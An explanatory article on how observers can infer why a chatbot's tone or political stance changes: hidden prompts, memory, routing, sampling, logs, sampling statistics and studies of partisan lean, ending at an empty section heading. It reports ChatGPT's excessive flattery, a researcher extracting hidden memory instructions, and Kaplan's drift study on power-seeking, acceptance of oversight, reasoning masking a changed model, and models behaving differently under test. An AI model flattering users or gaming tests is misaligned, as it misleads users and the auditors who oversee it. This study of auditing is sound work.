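# Inferring the causes of a chatbot's tone and stance from its outputs

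## What goes into a chatbot's response and what a log keeps of it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok answers a message with text that a large language model generates piece by piece. Every response has a tone, or manner, which may be warm or cool, full of praise or blunt, formal or casual. Many also have a stance, which is the position a response expresses on a question through assertion, emphasis, omission or refusal. When a chatbot's tone or stance surprises people, they tend to ask what caused it. The cause matters because a company's decision, a user's own wording and chance call for different reactions. Most people who ask have only the chatbot's outputs to reason from. Inferring the cause is difficult because much more than the user's message goes into a response, and little of it appears in the conversation on the screen.

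Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a coffee cart that assumes 300 cups a day from the first week and leaves out wages. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant and says the user has a rare instinct for business. This is sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise beyond what the facts warrant, and it could have several causes. Training may have rewarded praise. The company behind the chatbot may have placed an instruction to be encouraging before the conversation. A stored note may record that the user lost a job in March and took criticism badly. Ten messages earlier, the user may have mentioned that their savings were already spent. The message may have gone to a smaller model than usual, or to a new version of the usual one. Or the reply may be due to chance, if the same system praises such a plan this way one time in twenty.

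Some of these explanations can be true together. In an explainer on odd AI behaviour, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that a surprising output rarely has a single cause, because the components interact. For instance, the note about the lost job can soften a reply only if training has made the model responsive to such notes.

### From the weights to the words

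The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds to a given input. Training sets them in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. Post-training then shapes manner and opinions through example answers and rewards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge responses, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they preferred. If the judges liked warm replies, the model will reply warmly to the coffee cart plan and to other users' plans too. CSET attributes the excessive flattery of ChatGPT in April 2025 to changes in post-training.

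The provider or operator of a chatbot usually starts each conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user does not normally see. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the Claude apps do this in every conversation to supply current information and to encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. The prompt dated 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), opens with facts about the company's products, including the name of the selected model. Anthropic is unusually open about its prompts, but the published text is only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats get something different. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) regretted that the company does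 not publish the prompts for two other products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

The next part of the input is text about the user, including memory, which is information the system keeps from earlier conversations and adds to later ones. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, personalisation can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The system looks for context when it seems likely to help, rather than searching the whole history for each response. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to put her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a sign for Half Moon Bay, which his request hadn't mentioned. When he asked why, it said he had mentioned being there before, though a chatbot's account of itself may not be reliable. A remembered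 fondness for encouragement would be harder to detect than this place name, because it could affect the tone of a paragraph about coffee without adding any recognisable detail from an earlier chat.

Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's post from May 2025, gives some idea of what such additions look like. He got ChatGPT to print the text that memory appeared to add to its hidden instructions. The text included assumed preferences about how to respond, summaries of old topics, the user's messages from about forty recent chats, and incidental details such as screen size and the use of dark mode. Because the model produced the printout and sometimes invented entries, he treated it as probably close to the real text but not exact. The feature has changed since then.

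If the system searches the web or opens a file, the text it retrieves also becomes part of the input, so a cheerful article about street food could make the reply more cheerful. Memory can affect what a search finds, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to write the query.

The response also depends on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. A cue is anything in the user's messages or history that changes the response, such as a stated opinion, an identity or a choice of words. For example, a user who writes "Here is the plan I have quit my job for" instead of "Here is my plan" has added a cue.

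All this text goes to a model, and the model can change from one message to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* (August 2025) describes GPT-5 as a system of several models with a router that chose among them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. The following month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, single messages could also go to a different model, after which the default would resume (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI cut back some of this routing in December 2025, when, according to Gizmodo, it stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan to its reasoning models.

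Some ambiguity remains about which model and settings produced a response. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, from autumn 2026, the menu entry "GPT-6" covers two models, GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the "Pro" setting, while free users get GPT-5.6 Luna. A paying user who reaches a usage limit may continue with another model. The October version of the page also said that ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. The November version doesn't say this, which is weak evidence that the switching has ended. OpenAI also notes that in business workspaces, automatic reasoning can run while the menu still shows "Instant". A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says that the company changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the developer interface on 28 May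 2026.

Anthropic makes model switches more visible. Its safety checks cover everything the model takes in, including memory, files and search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a fallback to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the app then displays a notice and labels the response with the model that produced it. A user who saw this label would know that the model had changed, though a conversation about a coffee cart is unlikely to trigger checks for dangerous biology or hacking.

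The last step is chance. At each position the model gives every token *w* in its vocabulary a score, *z(w)*. The system converts the scores into probabilities,

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*, and *T*, the temperature, is a setting of the system and not of the weights. It draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input. Say the reply has reached "Your plan looks", and only three words are in the running: "strong" with a score of 2, "promising" with 1 and "thin" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 the chance of "thin" falls below 2 per cent. The draw has consequences, because each word becomes part of the input for the next: after "thin", criticism is the likely continuation, and after "strong", it is not. A temperature near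 zero makes the system take the top-scoring token almost every time, but even that does not guarantee identical replies. Rounding in the arithmetic can differ with the hardware and with the way servers group requests, and a near-tie between two words can then tip the other way.

A provider can also adjust the scores directly before the draw, or alter the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it uses to compute the scores. Neither adds words to the prompt. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) cites watermarking as evidence that this kind of adjustment is practical in a commercial service. Watermarking nudges word choice so that software can later recognise machine-written text. Camargo says providers could also use such adjustments to steer opinion or favour a sponsor, but gives no evidence that any provider does.

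The same message can get different replies for several reasons. If two people paste in the same coffee-cart plan, the model receives different inputs because their memories and earlier messages differ. Their messages may also go to different models. Even if everything matched, random sampling would still produce different replies. A shift is a change in how often a system shows a given tone or stance under comparable conditions, and it must be larger than the system's run-to-run variation. One gushing reply after months of sober ones is therefore not enough to establish a shift, which takes many responses and a rule for scoring them.

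A deployed system includes the model and everything else that shapes what users receive, such as instructions, memory, search, routing, filters and sampling settings. Products that use the same model can therefore behave differently, and a product may also use several models in a single afternoon. Camargo describes the deployed system as a function of eight components: the base weights, two kinds of post-training, the system prompt, retrieved text, changes to activations, changes to scores, and the sampler. The list doesn't include memory or routing separately, though product documentation suggests that it should. People who write that "the model" flattered them have usually observed a deployed system, and different combinations of its parts can produce the same replies.

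### Three records of one exchange

A log is the stored record of a conversation, and how much of the above it preserves depends on who stored it. A single exchange could produce every kind of log if the coffee-cart owner used an advice app that a small firm had built on a large provider's model. The firm's software would send text to the model and receive its responses through an API (application programming interface). The user would have a transcript, the firm would have an API log, and the provider would have whatever it recorded on its own servers. The table shows the most that each record could contain.

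| What went into the reply | User's transcript | Developer's API log | Provider's full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | No | The developer's own | Yes |
| Memory and retrieved text | Fragments, in some products | Yes, if the developer kept the whole request | Yes |
| Identity of the model | A name at most | A name, sometimes with a version | The exact weights in use |
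| Sampling settings | No | Those the developer set | Yes |
| Safety checks and routing | A notice at most | A stop reason, in some cases | Yes |
| Changes to scores or activations | No | No | Yes |

The record available to the user varies by product. ChatGPT may show "Sources" beneath a reply, such as a past chat or saved memory that contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that these may not include every factor, and a shared link to the conversation omits them. When Claude gained memory in 2025, Willison found that it searched old chats through visible tool calls, so the transcript showed when it had searched and for what. ChatGPT users can also download an archive. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, it contains their conversations in a structured text format along with other account data, although members of business and enterprise workspaces cannot export it themselves.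 The file can include slightly more than the screen shows. The sample in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, has a field beside a message giving the model's name as "gpt-4o". This field would help reveal a switch between two named models, but not an update that left the name unchanged.

The developer's log records the inputs much more fully, because the developer's software assembled them. It contains the system prompt, the note about the lost job if the app added one, and the settings the developer chose. It can also record safety checks more explicitly. According to Anthropic, Claude does not switch models through the API unless the developer has configured it to, and a blocked request returns a stop reason, which the log can keep. The log does not record what happens on the provider's side, such as a silent update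 to the weights, text or filters the provider adds, or adjustments to the scores. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, there is no separate developer's log, because the provider is also the developer.

Only the provider can record everything that goes into a response, and it may not keep that record. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so an inquiry that opened two months after the coffee-cart reply could find that the note about the lost job was gone. Some organisations use Claude under "zero data retention", which means Anthropic generally does not store their prompts and responses. Even a complete record of the exchange only identifies the weights, and explaining how training produced them requires the training records. It also lists the inputs without showing which of them affected the response. If the note about the lost job was in the input, it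 may have caused the praise, or the praise may have come anyway. To find out, someone has to run the exchange again without the note.

### Who can look, and what they can change

What an observer can learn therefore depends on which inputs they can see and which they can vary while holding the others constant.

The user can reword the message, edit custom instructions, turn memory off, or pick another model if the subscription allows it, and then ask again. Turning memory off is a slightly imperfect test, because OpenAI still allows limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, but it should be good enough for a question about a business plan. The user is also the only outsider who has the account in which the reply appeared, with its history intact.

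A journalist or academic with an account has the same controls and can use them more systematically, by opening several accounts, sending each the same plan, and changing one thing at a time. But they cannot recreate the original user's history with the chatbot. Embrace The Red warned in 2025 that one user might be unable to reproduce another's result for this reason, so failing to get the same flattery from a fresh account does little to discredit the user's screenshot.

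A researcher with API access controls the system prompt, the entire conversation history and whatever sampling settings the provider exposes, and can repeat a test as often as the budget allows. But the researcher is no longer studying the app itself, because the system prompt of the Claude apps does not apply to the API, and the API does not include ChatGPT's memory or menu. The researcher can approximate the app by pasting in a published prompt and inventing a plausible memory, but the quality of the approximation is unknown. The user, the journalist or academic and the API researcher all have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs.

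An auditor to whom the provider grants access may also see the system prompts in force on a given day, the routing records, retired versions of the weights or the model's activations. How much the auditor sees depends on the terms of that access, and an auditor who receives only a faster API connection still has black-box access.

The provider can see and vary everything it has kept. If it saved last month's weights, it can run the coffee-cart plan through them with this month's system prompt. It can also remove one stored memory and generate a thousand replies.

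## What one response and many responses show about tone and stance

A reader can judge the tone of a single reply without knowing anything about the system that produced it. The coffee-cart reply is flattering because it calls a plan brilliant although the plan leaves out wages, and it would be just as flattering if the system never wrote another like it. "ChatGPT has become a flatterer", however, is a claim about how often the system praises weak plans. The same distinction applies to stance, since one answer can plainly favour a candidate even if the system favours nobody on average.

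### How much one flattering reply proves

A single reply is still some evidence about the system, and in an invented example the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose flattery occurs in 30 per cent of replies to weak business plans under an old system and in 60 per cent under a new one. A user does not know which system is answering and considers the two equally likely. A flattering reply arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

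odds of new to old = 1 × (0.60 / 0.30) = 2.

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67 per cent. A sober reply would have had a ratio of 0.40/0.70, or 0.57, and would have lowered the probability of the new system to 36 per cent. If the user asks ten times and gets six flattering replies, the ratios multiply:

(0.60 / 0.30)⁶ × (0.40 / 0.70)⁴ ≈ 6.8,

which gives 87 per cent. Five flattering replies in ten would give a ratio of only 1.95, slightly less than the single flattering reply did.

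These figures depend on the even prior odds. If providers rarely change their systems, and the user initially saw one chance in ten of a new system, six flattering replies in ten raise that probability to only 43 per cent. The figures also depend on how someone selected the replies. Someone who asks ten times and posts the most flattering reply will have a flattering one to post 97 per cent of the time under the old system and nearly always under the new one. The likelihood ratio of that screenshot is about 1.03, so it is almost worthless as evidence of a change. The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. A stored note that raised the old system's rate to 60 per cent would explain the six replies as well as a new system would.

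### Who scores the replies

In practice, someone has to estimate the figures of 30 and 60 per cent by scoring replies, either by hand or with a program.

People are the obvious choice to judge how a text comes across. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research in which more than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Republicans and Democrats both saw a lean to the left, but they disagreed about its size, so a different mix of raters would have given the same answers a different score. Slant has to be measured from a zero point, and no neutral instrument can set one. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told the Washington Post that on most political questions people have to take the facts and add their own values, according to The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias,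 Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*.

AI judges are cheaper, and they can read thousands of replies against a written scale, but they have leanings too. In *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, the software vendor Promptfoo had several models score each other's answers on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4.1 leaned furthest left both in its own answers and in its judgements of the others. Two precautions are to use judges from different companies and to hide which condition each answer came from. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026), by Princeton researchers, took both and scored answers from −3 for the Democratic side to +3 for the Republican side.

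A biased judge does less harm when the question is whether a system has changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a judge's blind spots cancel if the same judge rates the replies from before and after. This is right when the bias shifts both ratings by the same amount, but a judge that misses cases also understates the change. One of Kaplan's scorers recognised only 77 per cent of answers known to contain harmful medical advice. If the true rate of such answers rose from 10 to 50 per cent, that scorer would show a rise from about 8 to about 39 per cent. It would show no change at all if the change were confined to the cases it misses.

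Some kinds of slant are also hard to score. As Vivek observes in an article on chatbots and voting, a chatbot has to decide which arguments to include and which values to emphasise, so an answer can take a side without containing a partisan sentence. A refusal can take a side too. The benchmark vendor Vetto checks whether a model that declines to endorse anyone still gives a partial endorsement through hedging, a sympathetic tone or one-sided language. A scorer who marks every refusal as neutral will miss this.

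### How the question changes the stance

The task matters at least as much as the judge. The simplest design is a forced choice, in which the model must name one of a few options and scoring only requires counting the answers. Neowin's *Researchers find potential left wing bias in many AI models* describes an early example from January 2025. Federico Ricciuti and Cesare Scalia asked many models to choose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. They ran each prompt 100 times and switched the order of the names in half the trials, so that a tendency to pick the first name would not look like a political preference. Most of the models with post-training chose Biden every time.

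A forced choice is weak evidence of how strongly a model prefers an answer, even when the result is 100 out of 100, because a low temperature can turn a modest preference into a nearly unanimous result. By the sampling formula given earlier, if one name scores 1 higher than the other, the model picks it 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.2.

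Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran the largest forced-choice test of the 2026 midterms. On 21 October his team put one question to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 through their APIs, with web search on. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the prompt asked whom to vote for in a given race, demanded a single name, and told the model not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". GPT chose Democrats 97 per cent of the time, and Grok chose Republicans 92 per cent.

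Those percentages leave out the refusals. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, re-examined Convovo's published data, in which each model answered 1,437 times, three times for each of 479 races. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times, despite the instruction not to hedge. GPT named a Democrat 1,082 times, which is 97 per cent of its major-party picks but 75 per cent of all its answers. Grok named a Republican 952 times, or 66 per cent of its answers. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but some reports wrongly described GPT's 97 per cent as a share of its answers.

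The consumer apps of ChatGPT and Grok declined the same question. OpenAI objected that the API test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, and it was right about that direct question. The wording was identical, so the difference must come from something else in the deployed systems, such as their instructions, filters or choice of model. But the refusal does not show that the app has no lean. Parikh said that simple prompts got around it and that the resulting picks largely matched his API results. A provider can change either how often a system declines or which way it leans when it answers, without changing the other.

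In ordinary conversations, chatbots often neither refuse outright nor pick a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude at first declined when a voter in Los Angeles sent it a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT told a voter in West Virginia that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, then offered to research the candidates using criteria he chose. A count of explicit endorsements would not include that conversation, although the comparison may have influenced his vote more than a name alone would have.

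Adding a reason to the question can also change the outcome, though not everywhere. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* describes a Spanish study from January 2026 in which researchers asked five assistants questions such as which party to vote for "if my main concern is housing". ChatGPT recommended parties in 43 per cent of cases and Grok in 36 per cent, while Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot refused more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet when the Princeton researchers had American users ask ChatGPT a similar question before the midterms, it named a better match in only 2 of 576 answers. The country, the month and probably the model were also different, so wording alone cannot explain the contrast, and a figure from one election may not hold for another.

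Results differ again for open questions about policy. The Washington Post tested such questions in June 2026 and classified the answers as left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced. The table compares the Post's figures, as The Western Journal reports them, with the results for requests to pick a party or candidate.

| What the researchers asked | OpenAI's system | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Open policy questions, June 2026 (The Western Journal) | 80% left, 3% right | 40% left, 33% right |
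| Which party suits a given concern, Spain, January 2026 (UOC) | Recommended parties in 43% of cases | Recommended parties in 36% of cases |
| Name one candidate: API, search on, October 2026 (林) | 75% Democrat, 2% Republican, 22% refused | 6% Democrat, 66% Republican, 26% refused |
| Name one candidate: API, search off, names supplied, 30 races (IBTimes UK) | 24 Democrats, 1 Republican, 5 refusals | 3 Democrats, 0 Republicans, 27 refusals |
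| Name one candidate: consumer app, October 2026 (IBTimes UK) | Declined | Declined |

OpenAI's system leans the same way wherever it takes a side between the American parties, but Grok's lean varies. Grok leans slightly left on open questions. When it must name a candidate, it leans heavily Republican with search on and mostly refuses with search off. In Hall's own account of the rater study, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Some of this variation may reflect different versions of Grok, since more than a year separates the oldest result from the newest, but the rows with search on and search off come from the same version in the same month.

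Parikh concluded from the 30 races that GPT's preference is "in the weights" and that Grok's comes from its search terms and sources. The first half is plausible, since GPT kept choosing Democrats without any search results. The second half needs more support. As 林 points out, the researchers changed two things at once in this test by switching off search and supplying the candidates' names and parties. Grok also refused so often that it made hardly any choices from which to infer a lean. Every request to its API also included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove, so they were not testing the model alone.

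Some researchers distrust one-line questions altogether. Khetan and Khetan (2026) object in *PoliticsBench* that most tests measure political bias too coarsely to show which values lie behind it, and they test eight models in role-plays that run over several turns. Longer exchanges resemble real use more closely, but they are harder to score and have more places where two runs can diverge. No format reveals a system's true stance. A measured stance applies only to the question, product and date tested, so a comparison over time has to keep the question and the product fixed.

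### Comparing a system with itself

Even then, two batches of replies will differ. If a system flatters 30 per cent of the time and someone collects 50 replies on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, the two rates will differ by more than 18 percentage points about one time in twenty, even if the system has not changed. A null test measures this run-to-run variation by comparing a system with itself, where the true difference is zero, and recording how far apart the measurements fall. A shift has to exceed that margin to suggest that the system has changed.

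Larger samples reduce the margin of error. During the 2024 US election, researchers at MIT put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected over 16 million responses, Kulp (2025) reports. They found that the traits models associated with candidates shifted over time. Frequent sampling also shows how much answers vary in weeks without major events, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot show.

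Few testers can collect 16 million responses, and few need that many. By a common convention, a study should be large enough to detect a real change 80 per cent of the time. Telling a flattery rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent takes about 40 independent replies from each system, and telling 30 per cent from 35 per cent takes about 1,400. Rare behaviour requires even more replies. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 per cent from 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 from each model. The replies must also be independent. A thousand answers to the coffee-cart plan give a precise rate for that plan but little evidence of how the system treats other plans.

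Kaplan's study, dated October 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to combine all this in one measuring procedure. He measured what he calls disposition, such as whether a model tries to gain resources it does not need, accepts being stopped by its operator, or refuses harmful requests. He did not measure flattery or political stance, but the method would suit tone and stance equally well.

He used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. Only Qwen3.5-9B can reason, that is, write out intermediate steps before it answers. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about acceptance of oversight, and another model rephrased each question in six ways. For harmful requests, he took 35 questions from an existing benchmark. A separate model sorted the replies into categories such as "seeks the extra resource", "declines it" and "hedges".

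Kaplan paired the two versions' replies to each question, so that a difficult question counted equally against both. When he calculated the uncertainty, he treated the six paraphrases of a question as a group, because they are not independent pieces of evidence.

For the null test, each of 40 model versions and settings answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as many as chance predicts. The scorer added little noise. When it scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time, and in the comparisons where variability was broken down by source, it accounted for 2 to 16 per cent. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the scorer would.

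Thirty questions were enough to detect a shift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, where nearly all replies were already good and varied little. In Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama, the smallest detectable shift was roughly 6.5 to 11 points on self-interest and 11 to 23 on harmful requests. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions.

### A changed model with unchanged answers

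A null test shows that an instrument reads zero when nothing has changed. To test whether it also responds to a change, Kaplan altered the models by known amounts. He fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of 6,000 medical questions with answers. He trained some versions only on correct answers and others on sets in which a fixed share of the answers was subtly harmful, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. He then compared each partly harmful version with the version trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

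Qwen seemed almost immune with reasoning on, but the same weights gave very different answers with reasoning off. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often Qwen gave the good answer on self-interest. The last column shows how far the model's activations had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement in the fully harmful version.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal reading |
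|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At 75 per cent, a tester who left reasoning on would have found a model within 3 points of the one trained on correct advice, and could have supported that result with a proper null test and confidence intervals. The measurement would have been accurate, but the tester would have been wrong to conclude from it that the weights had not changed in this respect. Unchanged answers show only that a system behaves the same way under the test conditions, and a change of setting can reveal a difference in the model.

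Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the 75 per cent version, 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the model had finished, reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning its way to selfish conclusions and then giving respectable answers, and found that pattern in under 2 per cent of replies. He suggests that training on plain questions and answers may have mainly changed how the model replies when it does not reason, and that reasoning may also restore some of the effect of its earlier safety training. He has not settled which explanation is right.

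Averaging can also hide a change. In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, the fully harmful version's overall score changed by no more than the noise, while its score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. Similarly, a chatbot's overall "bias score" could stay level while its answers on one issue shifted sharply.

Access to the internals would have exposed Qwen's change, because internal readings are good at detecting that a model has changed. Without a matched comparison, though, they are poor at showing that the change matters. Fine-tuning on correct advice, for example, shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model's behaviour on self-interest any worse, and that shift was about twice the additional shift from harmful content.

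The evidence is narrow, coming from one author, two small models and mostly one training run for each share of harmful answers. Some comparisons with reasoning enabled used different servers, which alone could shift a reading by up to about 3 points. The questions looked like tests, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could defeat the method. The main limitation is that Kaplan induced the changes himself and tested no closed models or provider updates. His results show that a change in the weights can leave the answers unchanged, but not how often an update to ChatGPT or Grok does so.

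## Why the same responses can have different causes

Kaplan changed a model's weights and, with reasoning on, still got nearly the same answers. Working backwards from changed answers to their cause is harder. Suppose a chatbot praised weak business plans in 20 per cent of its replies last month and praises them in 60 per cent now, and a null test has shown that the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The company may have retrained the model, or it may have left the weights alone and added an instruction to the system prompt or adjusted the scores the system uses to choose each word. The tester has detected a change in behaviour, but Camargo argues that outputs alone can't be used to attribute it to a cause.

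His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An outsider sees only a system's outputs, and so can learn at most how probable each output is for a given input.
2. Different combinations of weights and runtime intervention (anything that alters the output without altering the weights) can give exactly the same probabilities.
3. Outputs alone therefore cannot single out the combination that produced them.

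### The proof

Camargo proves the claim about equal probabilities for one kind of intervention, an adjustment to the scores. In a fixed context, let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives to token w. Let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities, as long as it uses only tokens that the original model could also have produced. Then some adjustment makes the original system draw from Q exactly, namely adding log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the score of each token. By the sampling formula given earlier, adding to a score multiplies the probability. At a temperature of 1 this gives

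P(w) × exp(log(Q(w)/P(w))) = P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w).

The results already sum to 1, so they need no rescaling. A second system could have weights that produce Q directly, without any adjustment to its scores. The two systems would have identical output probabilities but compute them differently.

The flattering chatbot is a case with only two outcomes, if every reply counts as either praise or criticism. The old model praises 20 per cent of the time. Multiplying the probability of praise by 3 and that of criticism by 0.5 gives

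0.20 × 3 = 0.60 and 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Adding 1.10 to a chatbot's score for praise and subtracting 0.69 from its score for criticism can make it praise 60 per cent of the time. A retrained model could praise at the same rate without any adjustment to its scores.

Collecting more replies would not help the tester distinguish the two hypotheses, because both assign the same probability to any given reply. The likelihood ratio is 1 for each reply and is still 1 after a million. More replies do help when the hypotheses predict different rates, as in the earlier comparison of 30 and 60 per cent, because each reply shifts the odds a little and the shifts accumulate. Here they would only give the tester a more precise estimate of the 60 per cent rate.

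The proof itself covers only one token in one context. It extends to whole replies if the adjustment is recalculated at every position, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Camargo calls the set of all systems with the same output probabilities a behavioural equivalence class. An auditor with unlimited samples could identify the class, but not which system in it produced the samples. He adds that hidden prompts, retrieved text and changes to activations can create similar overlaps, but his proof does not cover those.

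Reward-based training leads to the same algebra. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, set out the standard result. Such training typically looks for a model that earns high rewards without straying far from the original, and the ideal solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the original probability of reply y, r(y) is its reward, β sets the penalty for straying, and Z rescales the total to 1. An ideally retrained model is therefore the old model with its replies reweighted. If β is 0.1, a reward only 0.18 higher for praise than for criticism is enough to turn 20 per cent into 60. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula explains why a retrained model and an adjusted one can be so hard to tell apart.

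### How well real systems imitate each other

The proof shows that a suitable adjustment exists, but not that it is easy to find. Calculating it requires Q at every step, which generally means having the retrained model, and a company that had that model could just use it. Engineers who want the effect of training without the training have to approximate the adjustment.

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) made a large model respond more like a chat-trained one without changing its weights. They measured how post-training changed a small model's score for each token, then added those differences to the scores of a much larger model that had no post-training. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this closed an average of 88 per cent of the gap to the version Meta had trained for chat.

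| Test | Untrained 70B model | Scores adjusted | Trained for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Arithmetic word problems, accuracy | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |

Someone would have trouble telling the systems in the last two columns apart by testing only their manners, but would find a gap of almost 20 points by setting arithmetic problems. However, an outsider can normally test only one of the two systems, and can't tell from an accuracy of 32 per cent that another version would have scored 52.

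Training can also imitate a prompt. In *Prompt Baking* (2024), Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues trained a model without a prompt to match the output probabilities of the same model with one. One prompt was an instruction to always be sad, and the trained model produced gloomy text without it. On a range of instructions, the "baked" models came within 8 per cent of the prompted ones, sometimes after only five minutes of training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* had described a version of this technique in 2021, called context distillation, as a way to stop a prompt from taking up space in the input. A provider could therefore move an instruction from the prompt into the weights to save money, with little visible change in tone.

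The imitation is imperfect, however, because in long dialogues the prompted persona faded and the one baked into the model's weights hardly did. A tester could look for this fading by comparing the warmth of the chatbot's second and fortieth replies, but the test would probably fail if the provider repeated the instruction during the conversation.

Prompts also have limits that score adjustments do not. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that text prompts of practical length cannot make a fixed model perform every task. Counting gives an idea of why. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens but about 10^6020 ways to answer 20,000 yes-or-no questions, so most patterns of answers have no prompt that would produce them. Yu and colleagues also prove that prompts much shorter than the task rarely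 make a model succeed if it fails without one, and that prompts much longer than the task can outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different queries.

These results show that a hidden prompt cannot explain every behaviour. They are little help with flattery, because a single sentence can make a model trained to follow instructions flatter its users. They also don't give auditors a practical way to rule out a hidden prompt. Deciding whether some prompt of acceptable length would make a given model perform a given task is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, even with access to the model's weights.

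A hidden input need not be readable. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) describes how one learned vector, placed where a word would normally go, can preserve the role, style and constraints of a long prompt. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), directly altering a model's activations produces internal states that almost surely no prompt can reproduce. However, only someone who can see those states can use this difference to tell whether a response came from a prompt or from altered activations.

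Score adjustments can in theory make different systems give identical outputs, and several methods can make their outputs nearly identical in practice. Nearly identical outputs are enough to make the cause hard to infer, because it takes many replies to tell two similar rates apart.

### What an auditor has besides samples of text

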